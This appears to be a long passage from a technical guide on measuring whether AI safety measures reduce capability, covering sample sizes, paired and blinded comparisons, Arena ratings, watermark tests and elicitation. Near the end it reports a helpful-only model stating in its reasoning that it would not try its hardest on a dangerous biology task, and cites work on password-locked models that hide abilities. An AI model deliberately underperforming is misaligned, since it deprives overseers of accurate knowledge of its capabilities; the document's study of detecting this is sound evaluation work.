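A non-inferiority test needs 2,164 items for 80% power. Singh wrongly gives this number for a two-sided equivalence test, which can fail at either end. With 2,164 items and no true difference, the interval has a 20% chance of extending past the loss limit and a 20% chance of extending past the gain limit. It cannot extend past both in a test of this size, so the power is 100 − 20 − 20 = 60%.

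To reach 80%, each kind of failure has to have a chance of only 10%, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,998

Shieh's approximate formula makes the same adjustment only when the true difference is zero. Singh's item counts all rise by about 39% if the claim is two-sided. A tester who planned on 2,164 items would have a 40% chance of failing to show equivalence between two equally good models.

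### Why pairing matters

If the tester compares only the two total scores, the variance depends on the models' accuracy instead of how often one model solves an item the other misses. Singh calculates that MMLU would then need 7,727 items for a 2-point margin, about 3.6 times as many as the paired test. The paired test needs fewer because similar models tend to miss the same items, and comparing them item by item removes that shared variation.

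An outsider also can't estimate the discordance rate well from the two totals alone. If the baseline scores 80% and the safeguarded model 79%, they could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 41% of items. Measuring the rate requires per-item outputs, and none of the 16 published claims in Singh's audit came with them for the relevant tasks.

Researchers can collect the outcomes needed for a paired test and still be unable to run one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used 5,000 test problems and kept the outcomes for each condition, but did not link each problem's outcomes across conditions. It instead based a finding of equivalence within 5 points on the averages of three runs, and describes that finding as only suggestive.

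### How often similar models disagree

Singh's discordance rates come from public records of 1,707 paired comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The table gives the number of test items needed for a 2-point margin at the median discordance rate. Figures in the equivalence column include the correction and are rounded to the nearest ten.

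| Benchmark | Discordance | Non-inferiority, paired | Equivalence, paired | Non-inferiority, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 7,727 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,722 |

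Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more items. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many, because the compressed models disagreed with their originals less often on it. But many testers use only Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. At 4.8% discordance, a single run of Diamond can be expected to rule out only losses above about 3.9 points.

Across the 1,707 comparisons, the median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median score difference of 2.2 points, because most of the changes in individual items cancelled out. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same score, they still differed in which items they got right. The most extreme case was a 198-item geography test on which the compressed model failed 34 items the original had solved and solved 34 the original had failed, so a third of the results changed while the score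 stayed at 42.9%.

This is a problem for a company whose software depends on some of those 34 lost items, even though the model is as good as before on average. It also explains why so many comparisons are inconclusive. Singh splits the records into older models that volunteers had compressed and newer ones from a single vendor. In the older group, 69% of the comparisons could neither show equivalence within 2 points nor detect a difference, compared with 78% in the newer group, even though the newer models were compressed more gently.

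Some discordance occurs even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice with identical settings and found that 1.3% of items changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. They had switched off deliberate randomness, but computers round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work, and these small errors can grow into a different answer. A tester should therefore compare two runs of the baseline before attributing a discordance rate of 2% to a safety measure.

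Kübler and colleagues test whether losses outnumber gains among the discordant items. If the altered model is as good as the baseline, about half of these items should be losses. In one test, an altered 8-billion-weight model stored part of its working memory less precisely. Out of 25,282 items, about 1,240 were losses and 1,040 were gains. An imbalance this large would almost never arise by chance, so the loss of 0.79 points was real. Their figures imply a 90% interval for the loss of about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the same result would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Another variant of the model had almost the same discordance rate but no detectable loss.

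### Why compression is only a partial guide

The formula applies to any two models that answer the same items, but the discordance rates may not carry over to safety measures. Compression makes every weight slightly less precise, which changes answers throughout the test, and many of those changes turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A filter leaves most requests untouched, so discordance on ordinary questions should be close to that of a plain rerun. At 2% discordance, about 310 items are enough for a 2-point margin. On flagged requests, almost all the changes are losses, because a refusal or a weaker model rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. Zero loss is therefore a poor assumption when planning a test of flagged requests, which is another reason to measure the loss on them separately.

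Safety training changes the weights, as compression does, but it pushes the model towards particular behaviour. Its effect on capability depends heavily on the method. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing models whose safety has weakened after further training, reports that some repairs preserved scores on its capability tests. Another method, SCRUB, which isn't designed to protect capability, reduced the GSM8K score to zero, a drop that discordance rates from compressed models would not have predicted.

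A cautious tester would measure discordance on a pilot sample, then calculate how many items the main test needs. Card and colleagues found some support for this on the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, where the agreement rates of pairs of models on one set of questions almost perfectly predicted their rates on another. But a pilot with 10 disagreements in 200 items is compatible with a true discordance rate from about 2% to 9%, so it makes sense to plan for the upper end.

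A shortcut from the compression research, dropping questions whose result never changes between runs, is riskier. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness, and found 5,604 such questions. Removing them would nearly halve the test while keeping most of the questions on which compression made a difference. The margin would have to grow in proportion, since the same number of losses is a larger share of a smaller test. For a filter, though, the removed questions could be the ones that matter, such as a chemistry question that the model always answers correctly until the filter blocks it.

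### Error bars and related questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of questions that someone could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends publishing the standard error beside every score and, when two models are compared, the paired difference with its own standard error. If a developer will not release per-item outputs, releasing the correlation between the two models' item scores would help a lot, because an outsider can use it with each model's standard error to calculate the paired standard error.

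The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions of a given kind ended up in the test. Adding more school maths problems makes the maths result more precise but gives no evidence about chemistry.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM contains the same maths problems in several languages. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between scores within a group. On real results from Anthropic models, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, a factor of 3 means that 9,000 related questions give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones.

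Those factors are for the scores of single models. To test a claim of no capability loss, the tester has to cluster the paired differences, and the factor may be smaller or larger. It could easily be large for a filter. If one passage about a virus triggers the filter, the model fails all ten questions about that passage, and the tester has learned about only one trigger.

### Repeated runs

A model whose answers vary randomly may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this error, but it doesn't make up for having too few different items. Miller gives an example with 198 questions. With one answer per question from each model, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of answers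 would only lower it to about 6.6.

Miller's example assumes that rather different questions are hard for the two models. A baseline and its safeguarded version should be much more alike, so a larger share of their disagreement will come from randomness, and repeated runs should help more. But repeats don't add new items, so ten answers to each of 198 questions are still evidence about only 198 questions.

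Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in its answers, unless customers will use the model that way. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can make the results noisier. For example, a model that solves a question 60% of the time averages 0.6 on it over many runs, but at temperature zero it may score 1 on that question every time and 0 on a slightly harder one.

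Repeated runs also cannot remove the chance variation from training, which spread the scores of Yuan's eight models so widely. Singh compressed the same models several times, changing only the sample of text that guided the compression. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the scores varied 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the choice of questions would explain. This variation hardly matters to a customer, who uses one particular model and can test it, but it matters for a claim about a training method in general.

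### Many benchmarks at once

Testing on more benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. If a safety measure has no effect and a tester checks for a significant loss on 20 independent benchmarks, with a 5% error rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. *NOLLI* used a less strict version, the Holm method, which sorts the results from strongest to weakest and tests the strongest at 5% divided by the number of tests, the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on.

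The wording of a non-inferiority claim determines what the tester has to correct for. If the developer claims that the loss is below the margin on all ten benchmarks, the model has to pass every test, so using ten benchmarks instead of one doesn't raise the risk of a false pass. But with 80% power on each of ten independent benchmarks, a model with no loss at all passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 98% power on each benchmark, or roughly 4,700 items per benchmark at MMLU's discordance rate.

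A developer could run ten tests and report only the passes. A model whose true loss equals the margin on every benchmark has a 40% chance of passing at least one, so the tester should name the benchmarks in advance along with the margin.

Kübler and colleagues describe ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one test for a loss. Their pooled test adds up the losses and gains across all the benchmarks. It works best when the loss is spread evenly, but large benchmarks dominate the result, and MMLU-Pro supplied almost half of the items in their main test. Their max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a sign that strong on any benchmark in the set. It is the better choice when a safety measure might damage a single skill. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate results and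 does reasonably well in both situations.

The choice of test can change the verdict. One of the researchers' compressed models had lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test found nothing unusual, but the max-drop test flagged it. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.4% of the time. Since the researchers tested more than a dozen altered models, one such flag could still be luck, but it would be a good reason to collect more items for the benchmark that triggered it.

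### Small sets of long tasks

These requirements are hardest to meet on agentic tests, where a model works through a long job using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each task takes effort to build and may be expensive to run, so a test set may contain only about a hundred tasks.

If the two models' pass/fail results differ on 10% of tasks, a single run of 100 tasks can be expected to rule out only losses above about 8 points. The published gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 3.7 points. A measured loss of that size would have a 90% interval from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 8.9, so it would not establish that there is a loss or show that any loss is under 2 points.

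Even if the two models agree on all 100 tasks, the tester can't rule out a 2-point loss. The standard error formula gives zero in this case, which is wrong, because a safety measure that breaks 2% of tasks would leave a random set of 100 unaffected 13% of the time. An exact calculation shows that 100 tasks without a loss rule out, at the 5% level, only loss rates above about 3%. Ruling out a 2-point loss takes at least 149 tasks, with no losses on any of them.

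Running each task several times is the most practical way to rule out smaller losses. If 100 tasks range evenly from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and the safety measure affects none of them, the smallest loss that one run per task on each model can rule out with 80% power is about 14 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce this to 4.5 points, and fifty reduce it to about 2. Fifty runs per task add up to 5,000 runs of each model, which may be affordable for short tasks but not for ones that take hours.

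The result would also apply mainly to those 100 tasks. If the measure breaks 3 of them completely, a tester can confirm this with enough runs, but the measure could still plausibly break 1% or 8% of similar tasks. A tester who can run each model 1,000 times usually learns more about a small loss by running 500 tasks twice than by running 100 tasks ten times, as long as the other 400 tasks already exist.

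## When does it help to hide which model is which?

A larger test reduces chance error but not bias. If the people scoring the answers know which ones came from the safeguarded model and expect those to be worse, 10,000 answers will carry the same bias as 100. Hiding the models' identities from the scorers, called blinding, removes this bias as long as they can't identify the models some other way.

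Blinding matters only where scoring requires judgement. A program that runs code against tests gives the same result whatever the model is called. Essays, medical advice and ordinary conversation can't be scored this way, so the tester has to rely on people or AI graders.

### What a name does to a score

When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, many users complained that the new model was worse. VentureBeat reported on a website where users could compare answers from the two models without seeing their names, and the results people posted were split. These results are weak evidence about the models, since people chose whether to post. But the site let each user check whether they still preferred the same model when the names were hidden.

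Names also affect AI graders. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude graded one another's work under true and false names. The score for Claude's work fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% under the name Gemini.

Even a label that names no brand can affect ratings. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten AI models to rate lists of story elements on a 7-point scale. The same lists scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Neither study tested a label such as "with safety filter", but it would very likely have an effect too.

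The developer can bias a test too, by tuning the model to questions it knows are coming or by treating the tester's account differently. Hiding the models' names from graders doesn't prevent this, so the tester also has to keep the questions secret and send them from ordinary accounts.

### A blinded comparison, step by step

1. Before collecting any answers, the tester writes down the scoring criteria, the margin, the number of comparisons, and how ties and refusals will count.
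2. The tester sends the same prompts to both models with the same settings, and sends them to the baseline a second time.
3. An assistant who will not score anything removes model names and service notices, gives each answer a random code and keeps the key.
4. Graders see the two answers in random order. An AI grader sees each pair twice, once in each order, because AI graders can favour a position.
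5. The assistant plants a few answers with obvious faults. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a study of marks hidden in AI-generated pictures, mixed in ten images with clear defects and excluded raters who caught fewer than 70% of them.
6. Graders record their preference, then guess which answer came from the safeguarded model and say why.
7. The assistant opens the key once all the scores are in.

The second run of the baseline shows how much two sets of answers differ when nothing has changed. The planted faults guard against careless graders, who would otherwise help a no-cost claim pass by calling everything a tie.

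The graders' guesses about which model is which show whether the blinding worked. With 200 independent guesses, chance alone would rarely produce more than 57% correct. A higher share means that something gave the models away, but it may have been the quality of their answers. If the safeguarded model really is worse, graders who expect it to be worse will often guess right. The tester therefore asks graders for their reasons. "It refused" or "it uses more bullet points" suggests that the blinding failed, while "it got the dose wrong" suggests a real loss of capability.

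### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known blind test of language models. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

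Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. On the usual scale, if model A's rating is *D* points above model B's, the chance that A wins a vote between them is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The software computes the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models that never face each other can still be compared through shared opponents. With a gap of 27 points, 10^(−27/400) is 0.856, so the higher-rated model wins 1/(1 + 0.856), or 53.9%, of votes.

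The table shows how many votes a direct comparison needs, without ties, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rating gap | Stronger model's win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 27 | 53.9% | 1,300 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

If a quarter of voters declare a tie, the number of votes needed rises from 1,300 to about 1,700. Under a non-inferiority test, a developer whose models are truly equal needs about 1,000 votes, excluding ties, to rule out a loss of 27 points.

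Comparing two models by their published ratings takes far more votes than comparing them directly. If the baseline and the safeguarded model are compared only with other models, each needs about 2,600 votes, or 5,200 in total, to match the precision of 1,300 direct votes. This is true even when the opponents are evenly matched and their ratings are known exactly. It matters for before-and-after comparisons such as Arena's for Fable 5 in July 2026, which a later section covers.

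Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. With 1,000 votes, the 95% interval extends about 22 points either side of the rating. Sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the public release of its ranking software, puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 26 points above an earlier preview. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 43 points. Because of this uncertainty, Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's rank.

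A rating gap also measures how often voters prefer one model, not how much better its answers are. A 27-point gap could come from a slightly warmer tone in every answer or a serious error in one answer out of 13. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, which helps with the first case. But if safety training made answers curt and users disliked that, the adjustment would remove part of the decline the tester wanted to measure.

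### The dispute over private testing

Arena's voters don't know which model is which, but developers can see their own models' results before choosing which to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several unreleased versions on Arena under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

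Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical versions and each gets 1,000 votes. Each rating then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest will be about 22 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the possible gain but gives inconsistent estimates: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. It also reports a test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

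Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, that any developer could test several versions, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

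Arena seems to be right about how much luck can add to a score. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, which is close to Arena's figure. The gap between the identical copies is also about as large as chance would produce, but that supports the critics' point that a second submission can raise a score by luck. Under the 2026 policy, developers may still test several versions, but Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

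New votes don't remove the developer's other advantage, learning what voters like. The Cohere researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer could try ten safeguarded versions, release the one voters preferred and compare it with the only baseline version it tried. The released model might really be as popular as the baseline, but this would not show that the safety measure left capability intact, because trying ten baseline versions might also have produced a better one.

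Developers also receive conversations from Arena and can train on them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a training mix with 70% Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI grader, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result is still a good reason for a tester to use prompts the developer has never seen.

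### A randomised test on 20 million answers

A developer can run a much larger blind test than any outsider, because it can switch a measure on for some of its traffic. Google DeepMind did this with SynthID-Text, a watermark that lets anyone with a secret key recognise text from its Gemini models. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the test.

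A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, at random from candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the candidate with the higher score wins each match. The scores depend on a secret key and the last few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a text contains unusually many high-scoring words.

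There is a mathematical reason to expect no loss of quality. Suppose the model would normally choose a word with probability *p*, and each match has two candidates. The word fills both places with probability *p*² and then certainly wins. It fills exactly one place with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and then wins half the time, averaged over all possible keys. Its total chance of winning is:

*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

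The watermark leaves a word's probability unchanged when each match has two candidates. Using more candidates makes the watermark easier to detect, but it changes the probability and lowers quality somewhat.

In the live test, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of queries should otherwise have been alike. Across about 20 million answers, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was significant. In a smaller test with a public model, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality.

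This is strong evidence that the watermark made no noticeable difference to the average chat. Its strength depends on the number of ratings, which the paper doesn't report. The 95% interval for the difference would extend at most about 0.4 points either side if users rated one answer in 100, and about 1.4 points if they rated one in 1,000.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can miss several kinds of loss. Users often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, and a loss confined to a rare task would be hard to see in the average. The two rates are shares of the ratings given, so they would not change if the watermark led fewer people to rate at all. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark makes different answers to the same prompt more alike, but a user who sees only one answer cannot notice this.

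### Independent tests of the watermark

The claim became more important in August 2026, when Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the method has no "practical impact on the quality or content" of the output. As evidence, it cites Google's two experiments and Anthropic's internal testing, for which it gives no figures.

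In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. They ran the models on 500 general prompts and 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark, and repeated the unwatermarked runs with a different random seed as a control. An AI grader compared each pair of prose answers in both orders, with no labels showing which were watermarked. Before the runs, the researchers set how large a difference could be and still count as equivalent. Perplexity, in the table, measures how hard the text is for another model to predict.

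| Measure | Limit | Gemma-2-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose | 5% either way | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Win rate of watermarked prose | 45% to 55% | 50.1% (48.4 to 51.8) | 51.5% (49.0 to 54.0) |
| Change in programs that work, in points | 5 either way | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 (from just below −5 to below 0) |

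The prose results support the claim. On code, the Gemma result would satisfy even a 2-point margin, but the Llama result shows a loss and fails the 5-point limit. That loss doesn't contradict the mathematics, which describes the average over all keys, because a single key can do better or worse on a particular set of problems. It is hard to tell from one experiment whether that happened here.

Neither result settles the question for Claude, because Anthropic has not published the watermark's settings and users cannot switch it off. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the developer could easily produce the missing evidence, which is matched answers with and without the watermark.

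### Refusals and style give the model away

It is easy to run a blind test of a watermark because readers can't see it. Many other safety measures are visible in the answer. For example, a grader who reads Fable 5's fallback notice knows which product the answer came from. The tester can delete the notice but can't disguise a refusal.

Arena voters penalize refusals heavily. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's (2025) analysis of about 50,000 votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. Suppose a safeguarded model refuses 5% of prompts, winning 8% of those votes and 50% of the rest against its baseline. Its overall win rate would be 47.9%, putting it about 15 rating points below its baseline even though it has lost no ability.

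Kireyev used old chat logs to measure how refusals affect real users. The same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, so who gets a refusal is partly random. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

The tester should therefore report both how often each model refuses and which one graders prefer when both answer. Reporting only the preference can hide the entire loss of capability. Nemecek and colleagues dropped every prompt on which any version refused or returned nothing. This was harmless for a watermark, and removed at most four of the 500 prompts. For a filter, the same rule would remove exactly the prompts on which the filter reduces capability.

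Graders can also identify a model by its style. According to First AI Movers, the maker of the GPT-5 website told both models to give short, unformatted answers because they were otherwise too easy to tell apart. This improves the blinding, but it means the models are compared under instructions that most customers don't use. If possible, testers should run the comparison both with and without these instructions. If the safeguarded model loses only when graders see the original formatting, the safety measure has probably changed the style of its answers but not their content.

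### Voters reward manner over accuracy

Voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still prefer a wrong one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A safety measure that trained a model to admit when it doesn't know could therefore lose votes even though it made the model more reliable. If a measure made the model less accurate but left it sounding confident, the model might not lose any votes.

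Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard based on users' choices, found that users ranked GPT-5 lower the more thinking effort it used. Extra effort usually helps with hard problems, so the votes probably reflected something other than problem-solving ability. A tester checking a claim about ability should add tasks with checkable answers or pay experts to look for errors. Votes are better evidence for the narrower claim that users like the safeguarded model as much as the baseline.

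### AI graders recognise their own style

AI graders are cheap enough to score thousands of answers. Hiding the models' names prevents the labels from biasing them, but doesn't stop them from favouring familiar writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. With the names hidden, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places.

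This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Chae and colleagues. After they accounted for quality and removed two graders that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, models' preference for their own work largely disappeared under blinding. But the graders in that experiment saw lists of ready-made sentences, which have no personal style. The most likely explanation for both results is that graders respond to style, which blinding doesn't hide.

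A baseline and its safeguarded version usually write alike, so much of this bias should cancel out when they are compared. It may not cancel if the grader is the baseline itself and safety training has changed the safeguarded version's style. A measure that adds warnings to every answer could also raise a model's score, since Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. A tester can reduce these risks by using graders from several unrelated companies and having human experts score a sample of the same pairs.

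## How can a tester tell lost ability from ability that is not shown?

Hiding the models' names keeps the scoring fair, but it doesn't show why the safeguarded model failed an item. The model may get the same low score because it can't do the task, because it refuses or holds back, or because the tester's prompt doesn't suit it. Suppose a model that used to translate French medical leaflets well now does it badly. If safety training damaged its French, only more training is likely to help. If the model has learned to avoid details about doses, its French may be intact. If the new version responds worse to the old wording of the request, a better prompt would fix the problem.

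*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. Under this definition, a tester who finds one prompt that works has proved that the model has the ability, but failing to find one doesn't quite prove that the model lacks it, however many prompts the tester tries.

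A tester can often tell the two apart by reading the answers, since refusals, fallback notices and formatting errors are usually obvious. Deliberate low effort is harder to spot. Anthropic had an AI model grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version for signs of refusal or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a low threshold. In two, the helpful-only model wrote in its reasoning that it would not try its hardest at a dangerous biology task. In six others, it considered refusing but then did the work. An outsider who saw only the final answers would probably have missed all eight.

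### From better prompts to further training

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from 5 to 20 times more training computation. Gains that large could easily exceed the effect of a safety measure. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of effort, and how each can also hide a loss of ability.

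| Method | What the tester does | How it can hide a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Removes ambiguity, changes the format or asks for a plan | Customers may not write such prompts |
| Worked examples | Shows the model solved items | The model copies a method it no longer knows |
| Tools | Connects a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet | The tool does what the model no longer can |
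| Longer reasoning | Raises the effort setting | Extra steps correct new mistakes, at a higher price |
| Repeated attempts | Collects several answers and counts the best | One lucky answer is enough |
| Further training | Trains the model on correct answers | Training teaches a lost ability again |

If safety training damaged a model's arithmetic, a test that lets the model run Python may show no loss, because Python can do the calculations. That result is valid for a customer whose product includes Python, but it doesn't show that the model itself kept its arithmetic ability.

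Reporting the best score from many prompts inflates the result, as choosing the best of many versions does on Arena. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, therefore recommends splitting the test items into three sets. The tester examines two to five items closely, tries out prompts and settings on another 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

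Those shares make it hard to test a claim of no capability loss, which needs a large final set. Ruling out a 2-point loss on MMLU takes 2,164 items, so a tester who kept 20–30% for the final score would need between about 7,200 and 10,800 items in all. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which would leave 40 to 60 for the final score. But NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With a large benchmark, it makes sense to tune on a few hundred items and keep the rest for the final score.

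### The same budget for both models

Suppose the baseline scores 70% with a standard prompt and 78% with the best prompt the tester can find for it, while the safeguarded model scores 64% with the standard prompt and 77% with its own best prompt. The loss is 6 points with the standard prompt and 1 point with the best prompts. A developer that tuned the prompt only for the safeguarded model, since that is its product, could compare 77% with 70% and report a gain of 7 points.

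The tester should therefore put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model, trying the same number of prompts, tuning them on the same items and stopping by the same rule. The final prompts may differ. NAAIMES accepts different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its ability.

Both comparisons are worth reporting. A customer who switched models without changing anything else would see the 6-point loss. The 1-point loss suggests that most of the ability is still there for customers who rewrite their prompts.

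### How repeated attempts hide a loss

Even an equal budget can hide a loss. Testers often count an item as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, a score known as pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table shows what happens when a safety measure lowers the success rate per attempt from 60% to 50% on every item.

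| Attempts per item | Baseline | Safeguarded model | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 75.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 |

With eight attempts, the measured loss almost disappears, even though each answer from the safeguarded model is less likely to be right. Giving the two models different numbers of attempts distorts the comparison more. If the safeguarded model gets two attempts and the baseline gets one, the safeguarded model appears 15 points better.

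On hard items, repeated attempts magnify small losses. If the success rate per attempt falls from 5% to 4%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) falls from 33.7% to 27.9%, so a 1-point loss becomes almost 6 points. With eight attempts, small losses grow on items that the model solves less than about 26% of the time per attempt and shrink on easier ones.

Other ways of combining attempts give different results. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer of nine attempts raises 60% accuracy to 73% but leaves 50% accuracy unchanged, so a 10-point loss becomes a 23-point loss.

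Whether pass@8 or the average success per attempt is the right score depends on how customers use the model. A programmer with automatic tests can keep asking until the code passes, so the loss mostly means a higher bill. When success per attempt falls from 60% to 50%, the average number of attempts needed rises from 1.67 to 2, an increase of 20%. Someone asking for legal advice can't check the answers that way, so their chance of getting a correct one falls by the full 10 points. A developer that reports pass@8 should therefore also report the average success per attempt, which takes no extra runs.

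### Three ways to score a refusal

A tester has to decide how to score a refusal or a fallback answer. For example, a test might have 600 easy questions, of which the baseline model solves 95%, and 400 hard ones, of which it solves half, for an overall score of 77%. The safeguarded model has the same ability, but its filter blocks 200 of the hard questions. A weaker fallback model would solve 30% of those.

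| Treatment of blocked questions | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 67.0% | How often does this model give the user a correct answer? |
| Leave out | 83.8% | How often is this model right when it answers? |
| Credit the fallback model's answers | 73.0% | How often does the whole service give a correct answer? |

The same product scores 10 points below the baseline, almost 7 points above it, or 4 points below it. None of the three scores directly shows that the model's ability is unchanged.

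*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and can't improve its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. This rule is sensible for an exam, but it makes the score a poor measure of what a model knows.

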